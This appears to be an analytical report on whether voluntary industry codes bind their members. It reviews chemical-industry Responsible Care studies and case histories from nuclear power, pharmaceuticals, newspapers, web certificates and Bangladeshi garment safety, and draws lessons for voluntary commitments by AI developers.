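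Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found this on a much larger scale in *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), which compared 16 groups from around the world. In some places people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some penalties did not raise contributions. Punishing high contributors was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. This is a correlation between countries, so it doesn't show what would happen in a particular industry. Lo Iacono and colleagues, whose laboratories were all in Europe, likewise advise against extending their results to places with different cultural traditions.

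Fehr later reported experiments in which punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges, rather than the players, decided on the sanctions. An association could likewise give the decision to a panel outside the member firms. If members sanction one another directly, a developer with weak testing might join others in penalising a more careful rival whose published results make them look bad.

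### From volunteers to companies

Similar results appear outside student groups. Ostrom reports that more than 200 users of local forests in rural Colombia behaved broadly as university students did in the common-pool game, both with and without talk. Fehr and Leibbrandt found that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public goods game also used nets with wider mesh in their shared fishing grounds, which let young fish escape.

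The participants in these experiments were deciding for themselves, however, whereas a manager decides for a company. A board may see no reason to pay for a penalty that gains the company nothing, however angry its executives are. It may also be too eager to punish, since a sanction that drives customers away from a rival can be profitable. The experiments leave out this motive, because players who punished someone received none of the money that person lost.

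The stakes were also small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. In Ostrom's games where players could talk, raising the endowment from 10 tokens to 25 increased broken agreements from 5 to 13 per cent. A developer deciding whether to delay a model for two weeks may gain far more by cheating.

Perhaps the largest gap between these experiments and an industry body is that players had accurate information about how others behaved. In both public goods experiments that penalized individuals, by Fehr and Gächter and by Gürerk and colleagues, players learned each person's exact contribution after every round. In Ostrom's experiments, even the players who could only talk learned the correct total. An AI developer's rivals have no such view of its testing. The high rates of cooperation are therefore better evidence for a rule that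 outsiders can check than for one that depends on members' own reports.

Players also began every round with the same number of tokens, so a free rider gained no lasting advantage. But a developer that skips testing may start the next round ahead. Neither of the two standard games reproduces the fear of falling behind that can drive an AI race.

In these experiments, nobody outside the group could lose from an agreement between the players. If contributing meant keeping prices high, the same talk and fines would help the players run a cartel, and their higher earnings would come from customers. Competition law limits what rivals may discuss and agree on for this reason, so an association of competing firms may be unable to copy the arrangement that worked best in Ostrom's laboratory, where the players met in private, agreed how much each would invest and set their own fines.

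## Statistical studies of members and non-members

Researchers cannot assign companies to a trade association at random, so they study whether a voluntary code changes what companies do by comparing firms that joined with firms that stayed out, and try to allow for the other differences between them. Much of this work concerns the American chemical industry, where plants must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners belong to the industry's programme.

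### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000. The accident damaged the reputation of chemical companies generally. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

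The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice. Every member had to adopt it. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme and other industries had copied it.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's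 stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports of toxic emissions from factories since 1987, in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report for any year in which it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The reports cover members and non-members, and they began before Responsible Care did.

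A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave each of 246 chemicals a weight, equal to 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

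These scores have two weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and the number of employees is only a rough guide to how much a plant produces. King and Lenox estimated plant sizes in earlier years partly from the change in output that plants report on the same forms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, warn that this figure is unreliable because a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

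### Which firms joined

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care, and in 1996, 160 were, but they owned about a third of the plants. Members were larger and better known than other firms, and chemicals made up more of their business. Their plants polluted more than other plants of the same size in the same branch, and tended to be in the dirtier branches.

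This looks like the adverse selection that club theory predicts for lax programmes. However, many of the 1990 members had probably joined the association before it had a programme, so their pollution is weak evidence of what attracted them. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the estimated link between pollution and joining was about half as strong as for the 1990 members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. They also note that a dirty firm might join to learn from cleaner ones, which would be a good reason to admit it.

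Members differed from non-members from the start, so a simple comparison is misleading. If dirty plants still have cheap improvements to make, members will clean up faster than non-members even if the programme does nothing. If companies join because they find pollution hard to cut and want protection from criticism, members will clean up more slowly, though the programme may not be the cause.

Researchers have several ways to correct for pre-existing differences between member and non-member plants. With fixed effects, they compare each plant with itself before and after its owner joined or left, which removes the effect of lasting differences between plants. But this method learns only from plants whose membership status changed, and few plants changed status. With matching, they pair each member plant with a similar non-member plant, but they can match only on characteristics in their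 data.

Another method uses an "instrument", something that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical, which faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to cut pollution there anyway, joining Responsible Care costs it less. That makes its Louisiana plant more likely to be in the programme, though nothing has happened in Louisiana to change that plant's emissions.

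Suppose pressure of this kind raises the chance that a company's other plants are in the programme from 40 to 60 per cent, and that those plants emit 2 per cent more on average. If the pressure affects them only by making the company join, the additional 20 in every 100 plants that are in the programme must account for the whole difference, so joining raises a plant's emissions by 10 per cent. The calculation would be wrong if the pressure also affected the other plants in another way, for example if Dow applied in Louisiana what its engineers had learned in New Jersey.

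### Pollution

King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. Without fixed effects, members improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members on the score for relative emissions, or about 6 per cent of the standard deviation between firms (0.8 points). With fixed effects, the estimates also suggested that members improved more slowly, but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

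King and Lenox also found that total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 to 1996 than in the three years before, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms outside it, which then came under more pressure to clean up. If so, the programme helped to reduce pollution among non-members, which makes it look less effective when researchers compare them with members. Another possibility is that members had reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were, with fewer easy cuts left to make.

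*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to correct for firms' choice to join. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of reductions.

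An earlier version of their study, with 2,735 plants, is a reason to be careful with that figure. In it, members polluted about 20 per cent more per employee before the correction for self-selection and 3 to 5 per cent more after it, so most of the apparent harm came from which firms had joined. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The two versions differ on whether membership increased pollution, but neither found that it substantially reduced pollution.

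Membership could increase pollution if it eased pressure on a company from campaigners and regulators and the company then made less effort. In the earlier version, cleaner plants were more likely to let their emissions rise after joining, while some of the dirtiest reduced theirs. The programme may have helped dirtier companies somewhat while giving cleaner ones an excuse to do less.

### Accidents

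The same two economists found the opposite for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The table compares their two published studies.

| | Pollution | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3,278 | 2,963 |
| Firms | 1,759 | 1,867 |
| Years | 1988–2001 | 1988–2001 |
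| Main estimate of the effect of membership | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution | 69.3% fewer accidents (2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year) |
| Another estimate | 15.1% higher pollution intensity | 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, using matching |

Member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The 69 per cent reduction is relative to an estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, so the case for the programme depends on whether that estimate is right.

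For that estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants as their instrument. Federal rules already forced firms to control these pollutants, so a firm that emitted a lot of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. They argue that the controls had no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that cleans exhaust air does not stop a tank from exploding. This is plausible, but a company overhauling its plants to meet the rules might have improved their safety at the same time.

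Some of their estimates are also inconsistent with each other. They estimate that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants a year in a narrower category of leaks, fires, explosions and accidents linked to breaches of the programme's codes. This is nearly twice their estimated reduction in all accidents, which include that category. The estimated rate without the programme is also higher for the narrower category (6.70) than for all accidents (4.31), which is impossible. The two figures come from separate models, and at least one must be far from the true rate.

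The whole sample included only 304 accidents, and the main effects were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The matching estimate of 0.66 may be a better guide to the likely benefit, because it does not depend on the instrument. Given the members' actual accident rate, it would mean a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. But matching cannot correct for differences between members and non-members that the data do not record, so the evidence that the programme made plants safer is encouraging but not strong.

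### Why safety might improve but not pollution

If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that companies profited from improving safety but not from cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can prevent accidents fairly cheaply by having senior managers attend to safety and correct mistakes. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Reducing emissions usually means redesigning a production process or buying waste-treatment equipment. A company with fewer accidents also pays less for insurance and legal claims, but it may gain nothing from cutting a pollutant that the law does not restrict.

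Chemical companies seem to have a stronger financial incentive to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, which cause no sudden fall in share price. Barnett and King found that a chemical company lost about 1.4 per cent of its market value in the five days after an average accident, and a further 2.6 per cent if an employee died.

The programme could also focus managers' attention. It required plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to sign the annual report, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading companies put pressure on companies that were behind. These measures applied to pollution as well as safety, and government records covered both, so neither peer pressure nor public information seems to have been enough where compliance was expensive.

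A company that prevents accidents by making a cheap improvement it learned about from a code is doing something that already suited it, so this is weak evidence that the programme could bind its members. The pollution code is a harder test because following it meant spending money that companies would rather have kept. Responsible Care seems to have failed that test, at least in the years before it required outside checks.

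### What members gained from a shared reputation

An industry body can also protect its members' reputation without changing what they do. Barnett and King tested this using a sample of 735 chemical firms and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured how far every other firm's share price had moved from its expected value five days later.

Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began. Investors seem to have treated the whole industry as riskier after Bhopal and to have stopped doing so once the programme was running.

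With only three periods to compare, anything else that changed around 1990 could look like an effect of the programme. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. They also found that the improvement was specific to accidents at member firms. Before the programme, an accident at a member firm hurt other firms more than an accident at a non-member, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

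Members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. The benefit was therefore not a club good, meaning one reserved for members, and non-members were free-riding on a reputation that members paid for.

Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly by giving people information. Companies held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. This would fit the pollution studies. King and Lenox had observed that a trade association, unlike a union of fishermen protecting their fish, can help its members by changing how the public sees a problem without changing the problem. A company has little reason to do more if its investors and neighbours are easily reassured.

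### Outside checks and expulsion

The association later accepted outside checks. The industry replied to the research that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed an outside certificate of compliance with Responsible Care.

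Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions at member plants after certification began with the change at non-member plants over the same period. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

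These results count against the idea that Responsible Care had failed only because nobody checked compliance. An auditor can confirm only that a company follows the rules, and a company could meet Responsible Care's rules by having good procedures, even if its emissions didn't change. The results don't prove that certification was useless, because serious accidents are so rare that even a worthwhile reduction would be hard to detect.

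The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. It also reports that since 2017 members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45 per cent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent and the number of facilities reporting those pollutants has risen by 14 per cent. Without the same figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change is due to Responsible Care.

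Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more favourable to audits. Outside auditors certify each site that adopts the standard, which, like Responsible Care, sets procedures rather than limits on emissions. After correcting for which plants sought certification, Potoski and Prakash found that certified American plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones and complied better with air pollution law. The results may differ from those for Responsible Care because these plants chose to be audited, often to satisfy a customer, whereas Responsible Care's members had to accept certification or leave their trade association. Across voluntary programmes as a whole, Vidovic and colleagues list some studies that found large reductions in pollution and others that found no benefit or even harm.

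A threat of expulsion may affect which firms join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) draws on a comparison of four trade association programmes that Lenox and Jennifer Nash published in 2003. They found that programmes with a credible threat of expulsion were better at avoiding adverse selection, whereas Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms. Club theory predicts this, since a polluting firm gains little from joining a body that is likely to expel it. But four programmes are too few to generalise from with much confidence, and they came from different industries, so something other than expulsion may explain the difference. The comparison also concerns which firms joined, so it does not show whether membership made them cleaner.

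### The threat of regulation

In all these studies, members and non-members had to obey the same environmental laws. King and Lenox thought that the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had done better than Responsible Care partly because a government regulator backed it. They concluded that sanctions may have to come from informed outsiders with no commercial interest in the result. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed what he thought effective programmes have in common: first, pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and then impartial checks on compliance.

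Short and Toffel tested the role of regulators more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had promised to find and correct their own violations were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

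Regular inspections and a specific threat therefore seem to have different effects. A company that expects inspections has a continuing reason to find its own mistakes first, while one that signs a promise in order to escape a penalty may have got what it wanted as soon as it signs. The plants in this study made their promises to a regulator, not an industry body, but the same could happen when an industry adopts a code to prevent a new law.

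### From emissions to other conduct

Researchers could study Responsible Care only because the law made every large plant report its emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A study of AI developers' testing would face this problem if it relied on developers' own accounts, because it would have no equivalent of the inventory, imperfect as that is.

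Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a self-regulation programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most have signed the same promises, so a researcher would have to rely on changes over time or differences between the promises.

The chemical industry may also be an unusual place to test voluntary codes. Nash, in a survey of trade associations' environmental codes, observes that they emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Members of these industries had a strong common reason to act. Responsible Care still did not reduce pollution, and an industry under less suspicion would presumably have found it even harder to get members to spend money.

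The difference between the safety codes and the pollution code is probably more useful for thinking about AI than any single estimate. Some testing commitments resemble the safety codes because they direct managers' attention to faults that would embarrass the developer or drive away its customers. A release commitment is more like the pollution code because keeping it costs money and much of the benefit may go to other people.

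An AI developer that delays a release can lose customers to a rival, but a chemical company seldom loses customers by cutting emissions. If chemical companies would not accept that smaller burden without stronger sanctions, a voluntary promise to delay a release is likely to need more enforcement than Responsible Care had.

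## Case histories of bodies that disciplined members or failed to

Companies in Responsible Care at first reported on themselves, and for years the association behind it expelled nobody for ignoring it. Other industry bodies have sent inspectors into members' plants, suspended a leading member or taken part in a system that drove firms out of a line of business. The cases below come from nuclear power, medicines, newspapers, internet security and clothing. In each, a large firm broke the rules or resisted the body, which is when it matters most whether the rules are binding.

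### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government ones. Two months later the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board is made up mainly of utility chief executives.

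The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked in about 2010. INPO's inspectors judged how well a company ran its plant, including maintenance, training and whether managers corrected mistakes. They avoided checklists because they did not want managers just to tick boxes. The company then had to document what it would do about each problem the inspectors found.

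INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20, who spend two weeks there. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. The public does not see the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer does, and it charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, and the commission expected that if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss dropping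 it.

Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO for years over its Peach Bottom plant. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a 12-page letter to the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates reactors (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after managers reacted defensively. The grade improved to 4 in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Staff interviewed by the company also described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone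 in the control room was asleep.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown of Peach Bottom, but Pate's account does not support this. He wrote that the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to improve the operators' conduct, and that they went to the NRC after failing to get managers to act. The commission also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet the NRC did not close Peach Bottom until more than a year after INPO gave it that grade. The link to insurance does not seem to have been enough to make the company act either, since it had agreed in 1984 to let the insurer have INPO's reports.

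INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. The company blamed the operators and denied that its head office was at fault. Its chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant agreed, but the head of the consulting firm told Pate the next day that the problems began in the head office. The NRC rejected the company's explanation at a public meeting in September 1987. A spokesman called the NRC chairman's response the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard him give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

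That October, INPO's inspectors met the company's managers to go through their latest findings. The chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. Pate then took the matter to the board. In the letter that Austin forwarded, Pate blamed senior management and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and people in the industry concluded that INPO had real power.

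Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could help to remove managers who resisted it, but weaker evidence that it could stop dangerous conduct by itself. More than two years of INPO's warnings, grades and private meetings had not stopped the conduct at the plant. By the time the executives left, the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart it.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, nevertheless treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. As his title suggests, every utility depended on the worst-run plant, since another accident could have turned the public against them all. The industry's safety record improved in the decades after INPO was founded, but the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so nobody can credit all of the improvement to INPO.

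American utilities in the 1980s also rarely competed for customers, because most had a monopoly in their own area. A utility could therefore open its plant to another's engineers without helping a rival, and its customers could not switch if it closed a reactor for repairs. The oil spill commission warned against copying INPO wholesale in the oil industry, where companies guard their technology from one another and fear that safety agreements could lead to antitrust claims. AI developers also guard their technology from one another and have the same fear about safety agreements.

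### Medicines: the suspension of Novo Nordisk

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) restricts how drug companies compete for customers. Its Code of Practice covers the promotion of prescription medicines to health professionals. Every member has to comply, and a separate authority runs the complaints procedure independently, as Clifford Chance's *ABPI trade association member suspended for two years* (2023) explains.

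Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, offered a weight-management course that mentioned no product but its own, and it did not make its involvement clear. Someone complained about the course, according to FDAnews' *Britain’s Pharma Association Suspends Novo Nordisk’s Membership*. After an investigation and appeals, the authority found at least seven breaches, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI after code breach*. One of the breached clauses prohibits conduct likely to bring discredit on the industry.

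The ABPI's board asked for a further audit before deciding on a penalty. In March 2023 it suspended Novo Nordisk for two years, which the ABPI described as only the eighth such sanction in 40 years. The head of the company's British business had been the ABPI's president until the month before, according to the news report *Novo Nordisk hit with two-year suspension from UK pharma group* (2023).

Novo Nordisk lost its seat on the ABPI's board, its places in other ABPI groups and its access to the association's briefings. It could still sell medicines and still had to follow the Code. The board also required audits in late 2023 and 2024 and quarterly progress reports, and made the company's return depend on "clear, significant, and then sustained improvement".

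The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years* reported that the company said it was disappointed but accepted the decision. The company regained full membership in March 2025 after the audits, according to Pharmacy Business' *Novo Nordisk regains ABPI membership after two-year suspension*.

The case shows that an association can discipline a leading member even when its members compete with each other. But the breach was easier to detect than most, because promotion has to be seen to work, and anyone who sees it can complain. The penalty also looks small next to the value of a successful drug. Novo Nordisk may have cooperated to protect its reputation with its customers, who are doctors and a public health service, rather than because it lost briefings and committee seats. Resigning would have looked like a refusal to promote medicines honestly.

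It is harder to tell how far the ABPI deters other companies. It has suspended a member about once every five years, either because members mostly obey the Code or because its board is reluctant to impose such a heavy penalty.

### Newspapers: the Press Complaints Commission

Britain's newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after an official report gave them 18 months to show that they could regulate themselves without a law. A committee of editors wrote its code, and the PCC handled public complaints about unfair treatment and invasions of privacy.

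Sir Brian Leveson, a judge, later examined the PCC in a public inquiry into the press. According to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*, the PCC could not compel a newspaper to hand over documents. It could hold oral hearings but never did. Its penalties included publishing a critical ruling, sending the editor a letter of admonishment and referring the editor to the publisher. If an editor ignored a ruling, the PCC had no power to enforce it.

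A publisher that stayed out of the PCC faced no penalty either. In January 2011 Richard Desmond's company, Northern & Shell, left by refusing to pay its share of the PCC's costs. The PCC could then no longer deal with complaints about the company's Express and Star newspapers. The head of the industry's funding board told The Independent that other publishers would make up the missing money.

Desmond told the inquiry that he had lost confidence in the PCC, particularly in its independence. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* accepts that this might be partly self-serving but finds it easy to understand. The editor of the Star said that her staff kept following the code, which may be true, but the PCC no longer ruled on complaints about them.

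Firms that stayed could also put pressure on the PCC by threatening to leave. Its former chair, Baroness Buscombe, told the inquiry that the Daily Mirror and the Financial Times had both threatened to leave after rulings against them. She accepted that the balance of power might be wrong but said such reactions were rare. The PCC depended on publishers for its money and its claim to speak for the industry, so a harsh ruling put both at risk.

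Besides being easy to leave, the PCC failed to establish what journalists at the News of the World had done when they hacked people's phones. Its 2009 report on the affair appeared to clear the newspaper and criticised the Guardian. In July 2011, as the scandal grew, the prime minister said the PCC had failed. A body that could demand documents might have done better, even with no power over firms that wanted to leave.

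Leveson thought press regulation would not be credible if a national newspaper publisher could stay outside it without consequences, and the Leveson Inquiry judged the industry's proposed replacement by that test. He doubted that Northern & Shell would join. Tambini (2012), in *Leveson Report*, calls this the "Desmond Problem" and describes Leveson's answer, legislation, as the most radical proposal in the inquiry's report.

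The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) and the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) both relied mainly on embarrassment to discipline members. Novo Nordisk remained subject to the drug industry's code even while suspended from the ABPI, but Northern & Shell escaped the PCC's rulings by not paying its subscription.

### Website certificates: the CA/Browser Forum

When someone visits a secure website, their browser checks a digital certificate that identifies the site. The site's owner gets the certificate from an issuer, a firm that is supposed to check that the owner controls the site's address. A careless issuer could give a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, helping the criminal impersonate the bank. Browser makers decide which issuers to accept. If Google removes an issuer from Chrome's list, Chrome shows a full-page warning to people who visit a site with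 that issuer's certificate.

Certificate issuers, also called certification authorities (CAs), and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. A rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers. The forum cannot punish anyone who breaks a rule. Its *Bylaws* state that it has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others", and it is not a legal entity.

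The browser makers impose the penalties. In 2015 Symantec told Google that one of its root certificates, which vouch for an issuer's other certificates, would no longer comply with the forum's Baseline Requirements. Google announced that it would remove the root from Chrome and Android because the failure to comply put users at risk (Sleevi, 2015, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*).

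A more serious dispute followed in 2017 over how Symantec issued certificates. Google proposed to limit new Symantec certificates to nine months or less, stop recognising the company's premium certificates, and gradually reject Symantec certificates already in use. Symantec called Google's claims irresponsible and exaggerated. It argued that every major issuer had issued some certificates wrongly and that Google had singled it out, according to eWeek's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL/TLS Certificates*.

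Google went ahead anyway, and in September it published a timetable for rejecting nearly all certificates that depended on Symantec's roots (Google, 2017). The next month, a rival issuer, DigiCert, completed its purchase of Symantec's certificate business. DigiCert (2018) says it had to replace all of Symantec's underlying systems and check every customer again.

In June 2024 Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. The ban took effect that November. In January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to another issuer, Sectigo. It presented the sale as a way to concentrate on other products, but websites have little reason to buy certificates that Chrome rejects.

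Symantec and Entrust could not have escaped punishment by leaving the forum, because Google can reject a non-member's certificates just as easily. Browser makers can also punish a large firm more easily than most associations can. An association that expels its biggest member loses that member's money and expertise, but Google did not rely on either company for these.

Google still had to act gradually. If it had rejected every Symantec certificate at once, Chrome users would have seen warnings on many safe websites. With Entrust, it let certificates issued before the deadline keep working until they expired, so website owners had time to find another issuer.

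The forum's members vote on the rules, but Google alone decided that Symantec's and Entrust's failures were bad enough to exclude them from Chrome. Symantec complained that others had made the same mistakes. That complaint may have been self-interested, but a browser maker could enforce the shared rules selectively, and the forum could not overrule it.

### Clothing: the Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

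In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers. Within weeks H&M, Inditex and other clothing companies, most of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. More than 200 companies eventually joined, including many that competed for the same shoppers.

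The Accord was a five-year contract. Each company promised to make its Bangladeshi suppliers accept inspections and complete repairs by set deadlines, and to stop buying from those that refused. Each company also had to agree with its suppliers on prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their findings.

If a company broke its promises, the unions could complain to a committee with equal numbers of union and company members. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, a private hearing whose decision courts will enforce. A company that left before the five years were up would have risked such a claim.

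In 2016 the unions began arbitration against two global fashion brands, whose names remained confidential. The unions alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time or to help make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled before a final ruling. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

Walmart, Gap and other retailers, most of them North American, did not sign the Accord. Gap had objected to the legal liability it might create. In July 2013 these retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also ran for five years. The Alliance arranged inspections and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. But unions were not parties to its agreement, so they could not take a retailer to arbitration under it.

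By late 2018 the Accord and the Alliance each reported that their factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. These similar figures make it hard to argue that arbitration made a large difference to the factories, but they do not rule it out, because the Accord covered more factories, some factories supplied members of both schemes, and the Alliance's members were under pressure to match the Accord.

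Under both the Accord and the Alliance, factory owners faced much the same threat of losing foreign customers they could not easily replace. Arbitration addressed a different risk, that a brand might prefer to keep a cheap or fast supplier even though its factory was dangerous. The Alliance's members had to rely on one another to prevent that, while the Accord gave the job to unions, which had no commercial interest in keeping the supplier.

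### Control of something that members need

The table compares what a firm risked by resisting each body.

| Body | What the firm could lose | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Permission to run its plant, and insurance | The NRC and the mutual insurer |
| ABPI | Committee seats, briefings and good name | The ABPI's board |
| PCC | Good name, through a critical ruling | The PCC, while the firm remained a member |
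| CA/Browser Forum | Acceptance by browsers | Each browser maker |
| Bangladesh Accord | Money | Arbitrators, with the courts behind them |

INPO and the CA/Browser Forum could rely on much heavier penalties than they could impose themselves, because someone else controlled something their members needed. London's Takeover Panel had the same advantage while the Stock Exchange backed it, and FINRA has it by law. The ABPI managed without such backing in a case where the firm chose to cooperate, but the PCC had no other means of enforcement when a firm refused.

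Whoever controls what a firm needs must also be willing to withhold it. A mutual insurer has good reason to withhold coverage, since it pays for some of the damage from an accident. Frontier AI developers depend on chip makers and cloud companies, but these suppliers would lose a major customer by cutting a developer off. They would probably be more reluctant to act than Google was with Symantec, whose business it did not need.

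The enforcers also had to learn what firms were doing. INPO sent inspectors, the Accord sent engineers, and Google could read public reports of issuers' mistakes. The PCC could not make newspapers produce documents, and its investigations of phone hacking failed.

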